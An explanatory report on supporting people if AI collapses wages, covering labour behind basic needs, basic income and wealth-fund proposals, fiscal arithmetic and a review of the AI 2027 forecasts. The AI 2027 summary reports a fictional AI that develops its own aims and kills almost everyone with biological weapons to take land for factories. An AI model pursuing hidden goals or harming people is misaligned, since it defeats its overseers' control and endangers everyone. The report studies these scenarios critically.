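If wages collapsed as they do in Korinek and Suh's model, most people would need another way to get food, a home and care. How hard it would be to provide these depends on how much work they take and how much of the economy's output would have to be redistributed.

### The work behind basic needs

About four in ten of the world's paid workers are in industries that directly supply basic needs, going by rounded figures from the International Labour Organization:

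| Need | Rough share of paid workers | What machines already do | What still takes people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 25% | Sow and harvest grain on large farms | Small farms, soft fruit, most cooking |
| Water | Under 1% | Pump and treat it | Laying and repairing pipes, carrying water where there are none |
| Housing | 7–8% (all construction) | Make cement and steel, dig and lift | Most assembly, wiring and repair |
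| Energy | 1–2% | Run power stations and grids | Building and maintaining them |
| Health care | 4% (with paid social care) | Laboratory tests, scans | Nursing, examinations, most surgery |
| Personal care | 2% (workers in private homes) | Wash clothes and dishes | Washing, feeding and lifting people |

Better machines do not automatically replace workers. Tractors have existed for over a century, but more than half of workers in several of the poorest countries still farm, compared with fewer than 2% in the United States. A small farmer has little reason to buy a tractor where labour is cheap and loans are expensive.

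Few machines anywhere provide personal care, and most of this work is unpaid. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that people did 16.4 billion hours of unpaid care and housework a day, equal to two billion full-time jobs. Replacing wages with some other income would not relieve anyone of this work.

*The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all* (McElroy and O'Neill, 2024) estimates how much paid work a modest life requires. It traces British spending back through the world economy and counts the hours of work behind it, from mines to shops, then does the same for two cheaper ways of life. The "decent living" scenario includes food, clothes, nine years of school and a very small flat for each family, but no beds, cutlery or police. The "good life" scenario starts from what groups of British residents considered the least anyone should have to live on.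 It adds government, universities and the upkeep of buildings and equipment, and allows about four times as much for health care.

| | Hours a week per worker | Energy per person per year | Materials per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decent living | 26 | 89 gigajoules | 5.7 tonnes |
| Good life | 53 | 165 gigajoules | 11.5 tonnes |
| Britain in 2012 | 68 | 255 gigajoules | 12.6 tonnes |

The world average in 2012 was 37 hours. Redistribution alone could not have ended the need to work, because giving everyone the good life with that year's methods would have taken about 40 per cent more work than people were doing, even if the rich had given up everything beyond it.

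The 53 hours could be lower, because McElroy and O'Neill assume that Britain's supply chains stay as they were. About 15 of those hours are farm work, much of it done by hand in poor countries, and existing machinery could do most of that.

The energy figure depends even more on the method. If each of the world's 8.2 billion people used 165 gigajoules a year, the world's energy use would roughly double. But McElroy and O'Neill cite another estimate of only about 15 gigajoules for decent living, from researchers who added up the energy for each need separately and left out government and community services. The higher figure would require clean energy. The good life scenario causes 9.9 tonnes of emissions per person a year, while an equal share of the budget for limiting warming to 2 °C is about 1.75 tonnes.

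Robots would add little to this energy use. The good life takes about 25 hours of paid work a week per resident, counting children and pensioners. A robot that worked as fast as a person and never stopped could do this work for almost seven people, so about 1.2 billion robots could serve the whole world. At one kilowatt each, they would add about 3 per cent to the scenario's energy use, not counting the energy to build them or to run the AI that controlled them. Starting from one million robots, reaching 1.2 billion would take just over ten doublings.

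### Keynes's 15-hour week

In 1930 the economist J. M. Keynes predicted that within a century, people in rich countries would be four to eight times better off and work about 15 hours a week. He was right about income. Steady growth of about 2 per cent a year has made the average American almost seven times as rich as in 1930. But full-time workers in rich countries still typically work 35 to 40 hours a week.

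Part of the reduction in work in Britain depended on work abroad. McElroy and O'Neill cite an average of 19.6 hours of paid work a week for everyone of working age in Britain, including students and others without jobs. That can look close to Keynes's forecast, but people in other countries did 59 per cent of the labour behind British consumption in 2012.

One explanation for the long hours is that people used their higher productivity to produce and consume more. Workers in 1930 could not buy a laptop or a heart operation, and many people today would rather work full-time than give these up. Employers also have reasons to prefer long hours, since they have to recruit, train and manage each extra worker.

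What counts as a basic need also expands as incomes rise. The British minimum behind the good life scenario includes some meals out and domestic travel, which few people in 1930 would have called basic needs. Keynes recognised part of this problem. He thought people could satisfy the needs they feel regardless of what others have, but that the desire to feel superior might have no limit.

Averages also don't show who gets the gains. Someone whose pay has hardly risen can't afford to work fewer hours, especially if rents have gone up with other people's incomes. This explanation matters most for a world with AGI, because people whose labour had no market value could not choose between more leisure and more income. They would have plenty of free time, but what they could buy would depend on who paid them.

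### Cash, services and shares

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare four main ways to support everyone without wages:

- Universal basic income: the government pays everyone cash.
- Universal basic services: the government provides what people need free of charge, including food and housing.
- A sovereign wealth fund: the state owns shares in companies and distributes the dividends.
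- Universal basic capital: each citizen owns shares and lives off the dividends, perhaps with limits on selling them.

Cash lets people decide what they need, but equal payments work better for food than for care, because a healthy adult might live on an amount that would not cover a week of round-the-clock nursing. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) cites research which found that replacing existing American benefits with a basic income would move money towards childless people who are neither old nor disabled. Free services can go to those who need them most, but recipients then depend on the government's judgement of what they need and how good the services should be.

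Cash payments are a problematic way to meet the need for housing, because robots can make building cheaper but can't make more land near a city centre. If everyone receives the same extra income and competes for the same plots, landlords may collect much of that income as rent.

In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman proposed taxing companies and land, which he expected to make up most of the value in a world with advanced AI. Each year, large companies would hand over shares worth about 2.5 per cent of their market value, and owners of private land would pay about 2.5 per cent of its value in cash. He thought these taxes could pay every American adult $13,500 a year within a decade.

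For 250 million adults, that comes to $3.4 trillion a year, so the companies and land would have to be worth about $135 trillion. Paying in shares would also change who owns the companies. If a company handed over 2.5 per cent of its shares every year, its original owners would hold only 60 per cent of it after 20 years.

Since 1982, Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000, from a fund built on oil revenue. Norway has a much larger fund but spends the returns on public services. Alaska's dividend is the best evidence that a government can pay everyone a share of an industry's wealth for decades, though the payments are too small to live on.

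As the economy grows, a fixed cash payment steadily shrinks relative to it, while dividends tend to rise with the value of capital. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, therefore favour universal basic capital, or a basic income funded by taxes on capital income and rising with it. They add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate their basic shares, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. A ban on sales would protect people from bad decisions, but it would also stop them from selling shares in an emergency.

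### Proposals from companies and politicians in 2026

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026. AI companies would help start the fund, which would invest in them and in businesses that use AI, and would pay returns directly to citizens, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Fortune (2026) reported in June that companies would donate the shares and that the government would probably need approval from Congress to hold them. It cited industry sources who guessed at stakes of 1 to 5 per cent. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would instead require a 50 per cent contribution.

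Suppose the AI companies were worth $5 trillion in total and paid owners 4 per cent of that a year. A 5 per cent stake would pay each of 340 million Americans about $29 a year, and a 50 per cent stake about $290. For a 50 per cent stake to pay everyone $15,000 a year, the companies would have to be worth about $255 trillion. A fund like this could become important if AI companies came to produce most of the world's wealth, but it would do little for people who lost their jobs before then.

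Altman has moved from supporting cash payments towards supporting shared ownership. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports a May 2026 interview in which he said that fixed payments alone would not be enough. He now favours a public wealth fund or "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of computing power. Elon Musk expects a "universal high income" and says people will have no need to save.

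Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, is more cautious. He first wants governments to slow job losses, for example by insuring workers against a fall in pay and giving companies tax incentives to keep staff. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would support long-term payments such as a basic income, funded by taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains. Anthropic committed $200 million that month but gave few details, according to Fortune (2026). That is about 60 cents per American, so it could pay for research or trials but not for long-term payments.

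Politicians have made similar proposals. James Talarico campaigned for the Senate in Texas on an "AI dividend", telling supporters that if companies used people's intellectual property, "then we want our royalty checks" (quoted in Knight, 2026, *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*). In Britain, *A Piece of the Machine*, by the MP Byrne (2026), called for a National AI Dividend Fund.

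Critics question how serious the companies are. Tech Policy Press called OpenAI's paper a "policymercial", partly because its section on helping workers start businesses with AI doesn't mention a role for state or federal government. The criticism applies less to the wealth fund, which would cost the companies something, though they could choose how much if the donation were voluntary.

### The OpenResearch cash trial

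Growiec and colleagues note that no country has permanently adopted a universal basic income. Most of the evidence on how people respond to regular cash comes from trials. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped to fund, ran one of the largest. It recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes in Texas and Illinois. Starting in late 2020, it gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and $50 a month to the others. The larger payment raised the average recipient's household income by about 40 per cent.

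Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and the share who were working or looking for work was 2 percentage points lower. Their income, not counting the payments, was about $1,500 a year lower. They spent about $310 a month more, mainly on food, rent and transport, and gave more help to friends and relatives.

Few people stopped working when they received substantial cash payments, but they knew the payments would end after three years, which gave them a good reason to keep their jobs. The trial also paid too few people to affect rents or wages, as a national scheme might. Dynan and colleagues count it among several studies that found modest to moderate effects on work. They point out that policymakers might not worry much about people choosing to work less if jobs were permanently scarce.

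The trial couldn't test how people feel when there is no work for them. In a survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues cite, 67 per cent thought a future in which most people had no traditional job would be mostly bad. When asked how people should get an income in such a future, 39 per cent preferred guaranteed public jobs and 31 per cent a universal cash payment. In an experiment in a refugee camp, two thirds of the people given work were willing to continue for a time without pay.

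Dynan and colleagues suggest that public jobs in personal care could give people a purpose and meet a real need. Such jobs could also help if care stayed hard to automate. But a person who must take a public job to eat still needs to work, even if the economy would produce enough without their work.

### A budget before and after a tenfold rise in output

The United States produces about $90,000 of output per person a year. Paying everyone $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a single person, would cost over $5 trillion, or about 17 per cent of output. Dynan and colleagues note that this is nearly as much as the federal government spends on everything except defence and interest. If output rose tenfold and prices stayed the same, the same payment would take 1.7 per cent of output, while a payment that rose with output would still take 17 per cent but be worth $150,000.

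The government would also have to raise the money from something other than wages. Suppose it taxes wages at 26 per cent and income from capital at 15 per cent, close to the rates that Dynan and colleagues use for the extra income of the richest fifth, and currently spends all the revenue. The table compares today with two invented futures:

| | Today | Wages shrink early | Tenfold output |
|---|---|---|---|
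| Output per person | $90,000 | $135,000 | $900,000 |
| Share of output paid as wages | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| Tax revenue as a share of output | 21.6% | 17.2% | 15.6% |
| Tax revenue per person | $19,400 | $23,200 | $140,000 |
| Left for payments if other spending stays at today's level | $0 | $3,800 | $120,500 |
| Left if other spending keeps its share of output | $0 | −$5,900 | −$54,500 |

With tenfold output, the government could easily afford the $15,000 basic income if it kept its other spending at today's level. But people in a much richer country would probably want better hospitals and schools. If that spending grew as fast as output, the government would run a deficit even without a basic income.

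Higher taxes on capital could solve this. Paying the $15,000 while keeping other spending at its current share of output would require a tax rate on capital of about 57 per cent today, 34 per cent in the middle column and 23 per cent after the tenfold rise. The last rate is lower than the tax rate on wages in the example. The most difficult period would come when many people had lost their wages but output had not yet grown much, which could happen if AI took over office work years before robots were plentiful.

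In models based on real budgets, the results also depend on what governments do with growth. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) simulates automation that raises the European Union's output by 12 per cent. If public services grow in line with what people want, budget deficits rise by nearly 1 per cent of output, because automation moves income from heavily taxed wages to lightly taxed capital. If governments provide only the services they do now, deficits fall by 1.5 per cent.

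US federal debt also depends on who gets the gains from AI. Dynan and colleagues estimate that if AI adds 1 percentage point to yearly productivity growth and all the gains go to capital, debt after 30 years would be lower by 49 per cent of GDP. If the highest-paid workers also shared the gains, and so paid higher tax rates on them, they estimate that debt would be lower by 94 per cent of GDP.

Taxes on capital are difficult to raise because they discourage investment and companies can move abroad. An advantage of Altman's plan is that it taxes land, which can't move. Some economists propose a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. Growiec and colleagues think a token tax could reduce inequality at first but would eventually raise little, because most income would go to the owners of scarce chips and robots rather than to the owners of AI software. Korinek and Lockwood,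 in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, suggest relying on consumption taxes once AI displaces labour, so that people who live off capital would pay when they spend their money, wherever they earned it.

### When states and owners no longer need workers

A government that can afford to support everyone may not want to. Trammell and Ho describe a common argument that democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution partly because factories needed educated workers, who lived close together in cities and could strike if nobody listened to them. Once robots do all the work, strikes have no effect, and the robots' owners have less reason to share.

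Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe an "intelligence curse", by analogy with the resource curse. A government that lives off oil has less need to educate or consult its people than one that lives off their taxes, and a government that lived off AI might behave the same way. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process, "gradual disempowerment", in which companies and governments hand over one task after another to AI because each handover is useful. Without anyone having to intend it, the institutions that used to depend on people eventually stop responding to them.

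Soldiers and police officers are another check on governments, because they can refuse to obey. Amodei warns that a fully automated army of drones could carry out unlawful orders that human professionals would be more likely to reject. Without that check, voters could find it harder to hold a government to its promise to support them.

Trammell and Ho suggest that the argument may be too fatalistic. Almost every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour is not considered very valuable, especially the elderly. Taxpayers keep contributing because the legal system, which their taxes fund, punishes those who don't. In principle, such an arrangement could last indefinitely.

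Pensions are good evidence that people will support others who don't work, but pensioners have advantages that a whole population without work might lack. They used to work, most have relatives who still do, and workers expect to become pensioners themselves. The oil monarchies of the Gulf are a closer comparison. Kuwait and Qatar have provided their citizens with health care, housing support and public jobs for decades, although oil brings in most of the money and foreigners do most of the work. Their rulers share little power, and the foreign workers don't get the same benefits. Basic needs can therefore be secure without political power, at least for people the rulers choose to include.

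A legal right to payments gives limited protection. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut that year's dividend by about half to save money, and the state's highest court ruled that he could. The tenfold budget also gives owners less reason to resist, since the original $15,000 would cost them very little. But Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than capital income. If output grew by 18 per cent a year and the payment by 2 per cent, the payment's cost would fall from 17 per cent of output to less than 1 per cent in 20 years. Recipients could still buy about 50 per cent more than at the start, but their share of the economy, and perhaps their influence, would almost disappear.

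Ownership would give people a stronger position. Trammell and Ho point out that shareholders can vote on how a company behaves and still receive dividends if it moves abroad. Shares are worthless if courts stop enforcing property rights, but the rich need those courts too, so it would be harder for them to take everyone else's shares without threatening their own. As an extreme case, they imagine giving every citizen some robots or equipment with a kill switch. Citizens could switch the machines off as a kind of strike, but anyone who hacked the switches could shut down food production or a hospital.

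They add that people should consider such options before they lose the power to demand them. This is a good reason to set up a fund early, even if it pays almost nothing at first. A small stake could grow in value with AI, and people who waited until their labour was worthless would have much less bargaining power.

### Countries that own little AI

A country can use taxes and shares to support everyone only if it has access to the wealth that AI produces. A few companies in a few countries own the leading models, and Korinek considers the challenge most severe when it comes to distributing income between countries. Mureithi (2026), in *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation*, names Kenya, India, Nigeria and the Philippines as places where many people do outsourced work, such as customer support, that AI could take over.

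Poor countries could lose factory and farm exports too. According to McElroy and O'Neill, 21 per cent of the work done in India in 2012 went into goods and services for other countries. If robots in Britain could do that work more cheaply, British consumers would still get the products, but Indian workers would lose the income. Cheaper imports would help people only if they still had something to sell to pay for them.

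Foreign ownership makes it harder for governments to replace lost wages. Bastani and colleagues find that if foreign investors own the capital behind automation, government budgets in the European Union can get worse even when governments don't expand public services. The profits go abroad, where the owners spend them and may also pay their taxes. One proposal that Growiec and colleagues discuss would base a company's contribution to a public fund on its sales in each country. A company that moved its headquarters would still have to contribute wherever it had customers. But a country with a small or poor market would raise little this way, and the company could threaten to stop selling there.

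Some poor countries have copper, other minerals or plenty of sunlight, which a growing robot industry would need. These resources could bring in large sums, but the money would go first to governments and mine owners, which is what caused the original resource curse.

The remaining option is for rich countries to pay. Giving three billion people in poor countries $3,000 each a year would cost $9 trillion, or about 8 per cent of current world output of roughly $115 trillion. If output rose tenfold, the same sum would be about 0.8 per cent. Since 1970 the United Nations has asked rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of their national income in aid, and most have never done so.

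## The AI 2027 scenario compared with what happened

AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025, gives dates for nearly every step of the path to superintelligence, including the robot factories and the income that people live on afterwards. Most forecasts date only one step. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

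The title of *AI 2027* is a little misleading, because the authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI but their median estimates were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that its overall pace was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Someone who thinks the dates are too early may therefore agree with most of the authors.

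### From automated coding to a robot economy

The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In early 2026 its AI makes algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster. In March 2027 a model called Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. Progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because people have to choose the experiments and the experiments take time. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. Its 300,000 copies make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and superintelligence arrives in December.

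By then Agent-4 has developed aims of its own, and someone has leaked a memo that warns about them. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company slows down and people stay in control. In the other, the company races on, and during 2028 the AI directs human workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses as they build factories in special economic zones. By the end of that year the zones produce a million robots a month, and the robot economy doubles in about a year, close to Davidson and Hadshar's estimate. In 2029 most people live on a luxurious universal basic income. In mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons to take their land for more factories.

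### How a century of research becomes a year

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long people would need for each step without help from AI or more computing power. It then estimates how much AI would speed up the work.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Speed of algorithmic progress | Time people alone would need for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
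| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 times | |

People alone would need more than a century. But at 25 times the normal speed, the 19 years in the second row shrink to nine months, and at 250 times, to four weeks. The speed rises from 25 to 250 times during this step, so the forecast for it is a little under four months. The median for the whole path is about a year. The forecast is very uncertain, with an 80 per cent range for superintelligence that runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

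The speed-up estimates come mostly from judgement and small surveys. A superhuman coder might write code 100 times as fast, but researchers would still have to wait for results and think about them. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore multiply several smaller benefits. The company could use all its chips for the most urgent project (1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less computing power (1.2 to 2) and test more in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5). After a small deduction because copies of one model share blind spots, the product is 5.8, which they lower to 5.

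The same method gave a speedup of 417 times for the superhuman AI researcher, which they thought was too high, so they turned to surveys. Based on informal polls, they estimate that if everyone at a company worked 30 times as fast on the same chips, progress would be only about 7 times as fast as now, because each person would have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of work. They multiply this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers, and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best researcher. They then cut the result by about half because the copies lack variety, which gives a speedup of 26 times.

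For the next milestone, a superintelligent AI researcher, they asked researchers they knew at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much talent affects the speed of progress. The median answers implied that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if all its staff had the best person's research taste than if they all had typical taste. A superintelligent AI researcher is, by definition, two such gaps above the best human, which multiplies the speed by about 10. The final factor of 8 is a rough guess.

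*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that the fast dates depend on these factors. Amdahl's law says that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole, like the weak links in Jones's model. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that an AI with better taste would learn more from each experiment, even if the experiment took just as long. This is logically sound, but it makes the forecast depend on how far research taste can improve beyond the human range, and nobody has data on that.

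Modest changes to the inputs also matter. The 19-year figure is based on people needing five years to get from an AI as good as a typical researcher to one as good as the best. If they needed ten, the same formula would give 60 years, and the step would take about 11 months instead of four. Kokotajlo and Lifland's assumptions imply a return to research, *r*, of about 4, whereas Forethought's corrected estimate was 1.2.

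### The predictions for 2025

In Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the scenario's own team compares it with the first nine months or so of events:

| | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
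| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months among the top American companies |
| Agents as personal assistants | Few people use them | Few people used them |

Overall, they found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75 per cent after a preliminary look at newer data. The result depends on how they combine the predictions, since averaging the individual items instead of the categories had already given 75 per cent in February, but nearly half of those items concerned computing power.

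The prediction for METR's coding time horizons is hard to grade because the team published the wrong curve. The horizons grew at 66 per cent of the pace on the scenario's original graph, but at 104 per cent of the pace that the underlying model should have produced.

Other forecasters also expected too much progress on SWE-bench. Respondents to a survey covered in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* predicted a top score of 88 per cent by the end of 2025, but the best score was 81 per cent. They predicted only about half the revenue that the AI companies earned.

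The worst miss was on AI's uplift to research, the step that matters most for recursive self-improvement. Second Thoughts points out that, by the team's own estimate, this uplift had reached only 17 per cent of the predicted level, and argues that the 65 per cent mostly reflects things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Part of the miss came from the team's starting estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, which it later decided was too high.

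Many of the successful predictions could hardly have failed. The scenario describes agents as impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, which would be true of almost any new technology. Its account of how companies train a model to be helpful and honest was already accurate when it came out, as Lifland and Kokotajlo admit. This helps explain why *Checking in on AI-2027*, which notes that these predictions were the easiest to verify, concluded in September 2025 that reality was only about a month behind the scenario. The predicted SWE-bench score and revenue figure, one of which was wrong, are better tests because either could have failed.

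### The predictions for 2026

In February 2026, the scenario's team listed the figures it would watch until the end of the year. The first three rows below are from that list, and the last two are from the scenario itself.

| | Scenario, end of 2026 | Record in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of algorithmic progress from AI | 1.9 times | About 2.4 times at Anthropic, on METR's central estimates |
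| Leading company's annualised revenue | $55 billion | About $50 billion (OpenAI) |
| Coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | About three working weeks long | METR has too few long tasks to tell |
| Computation used to train the leading model | 4 × 10^27 operations | Under 10^26 for most of the year's Claude models |
| Jobs | AI takes some and creates others | Unemployment at 4.0%, with hiring stalled |

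The revenue figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarised in December. It is close to the prediction, and a reply to Second Thoughts from the scenario's side says the leading companies' combined revenue has exceeded the prediction.

The forecast for training computation was much further off. Even if the biggest models used more than most, the two figures differ by at least a factor of forty. AI 2027 predicted that giant training runs would drive progress, but Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of it. This makes the scenario a weaker explanation of progress, even where its dates are accurate.

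AI 2027 predicted that AI would take some jobs and create others, which is too vague to test because it could happen in almost any year. It also predicted that the stock market would rise 30 per cent in 2026 and that 10,000 people would protest against AI in Washington. Anyone can check these two predictions, but they reveal little about whether AI can improve itself.

### Ahead of schedule, by one calculation

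Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's report within a week in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculate that AI alone has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast and that this is five months ahead of the scenario. If the pace has risen by 90 per cent and AI is responsible for four fifths of the rise, AI has added 72 per cent, which is consistent with the figure of 1.7.

A simple comparison with the scenario's text gives a smaller lead. The scenario's speed-ups apply only to algorithms, which it counts as half of normal progress, so an overall pace of 1.7 means that algorithms improve 2.4 times as fast. The scenario's figure is 1.9 at the end of 2026 and 3 in January 2027, which would put Anthropic two or three months ahead. METR's lower estimate, which uses models from all developers, gives a speed-up of only about 1.6, which is behind the scenario's schedule. The Anthropic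 figure is the fairer comparison because the scenario is about a leading company, but the data are too uncertain to show that actual progress is ahead of the scenario.

Mowshowitz also puts the pace several months ahead. He adds that the acceleration should have surprised people less, since six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

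After AI 2027 was published, its team moved their forecasts later than 2027, then back towards it. Lifland made his estimates somewhat later in a May 2025 revision, a month after publication, according to a note in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model had, largely because the team expected less help from AI before that point. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50 per cent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029.

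After METR's report, every forecaster on the team thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Lifland and colleagues tried several methods:

- A straight-line extension of recent gains in research taste gives July or September 2027.
- Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated point to late 2027.
- Staff estimates of their own uplift point to mid-2028.
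- The team's full model, restricted to simulations that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

These methods agree fairly well, but they all rely on data from Anthropic, so an error in those data could affect them all. The full model had also just failed a test, because even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 below 4 per cent. The team has no firm explanation for the miss. The miss is a reason to take fast progress more seriously, but also to put less trust in the model that now predicts it.

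### AI as a normal technology

In the same month as the scenario, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Like Jones, they expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. On this view, a better model does not transform a hospital until the hospital changes its procedures, staff training and rules about who is responsible for mistakes.

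Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They argue that how fast people and organisations change will determine when the effects arrive. They also see a widening gap between AI's abilities on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones.

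Much of the 2026 record fits this view. AI proved famous conjectures and sped up research at Anthropic, but most executives in a survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues saw no effect on their firms. METR's staff did not find any of the model-designed evaluations useful. Revenue fits less well, because customers have started paying for AI at least as fast as AI 2027 predicted. But a firm can buy AI long before it works out how to use it well, so rapid sales are compatible with slow reorganisation.

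The calm labour market is weak evidence against the scenario, because the scenario's large disruption comes later. In the scenario, companies have almost stopped hiring new programmers by July 2027, when OpenBrain releases a cheap AI that can do remote work. Kapoor and colleagues would expect most firms to still be adapting at that point. If a model of that quality appears and hiring barely changes for several years, the scenario will have been wrong about the economy even if it was right about AI research.

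The disagreement is larger over what happens after superintelligence. AI 2027 allows for slow institutions, and new medicines in the scenario still wait for regulators in 2028. But it predicts that military competition will persuade governments to waive the rules inside the special economic zones. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is strongest if governments refuse to waive them.

### Dated forecasts about different events

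Forecasts that sound contradictory may be about different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 panel | AI progress becomes three times as fast | By 2029 | Experts 20%, superforecasters 8% |
| Redwood Research | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 | About 6% |
| Jack Clark | AI can build its successor without people | End of 2028 | 60% |
| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 | 65% |
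| Lifland and colleagues | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | 35–65% |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Their 8 per cent estimate looks low now that METR has found a doubling at Anthropic, although that result covers only one company and gradable tasks. The panel's question is about the speed of progress, which could triple while people still led the research. Clark's question is about who does the work, and AI could take over all of it without tripling the pace if experiments ran short of computing power.

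Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave his provisional estimate of 65 per cent in November 2026. By minimal AGI he means roughly an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. Such an AI, like the AGI that Genewein and colleagues define, might be unable to do AI research, so Legg's forecast could come true even if Clark's failed. Lifland and colleagues set a far higher standard, yet the top of their range is as high as Legg's figure, so they are more optimistic than he is about AI's abilities, despite the similar numbers.

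Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but too loosely for anyone to say exactly what would count. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* therefore supplies its own definition and gives a 6 per cent chance that AI will meet it by then.

Lifland and colleagues say a superhuman AI researcher exists once a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. This definition is precise but hard to check, because no company will ever face that choice. Outsiders would have to infer the answer from what the company's remaining human researchers do.
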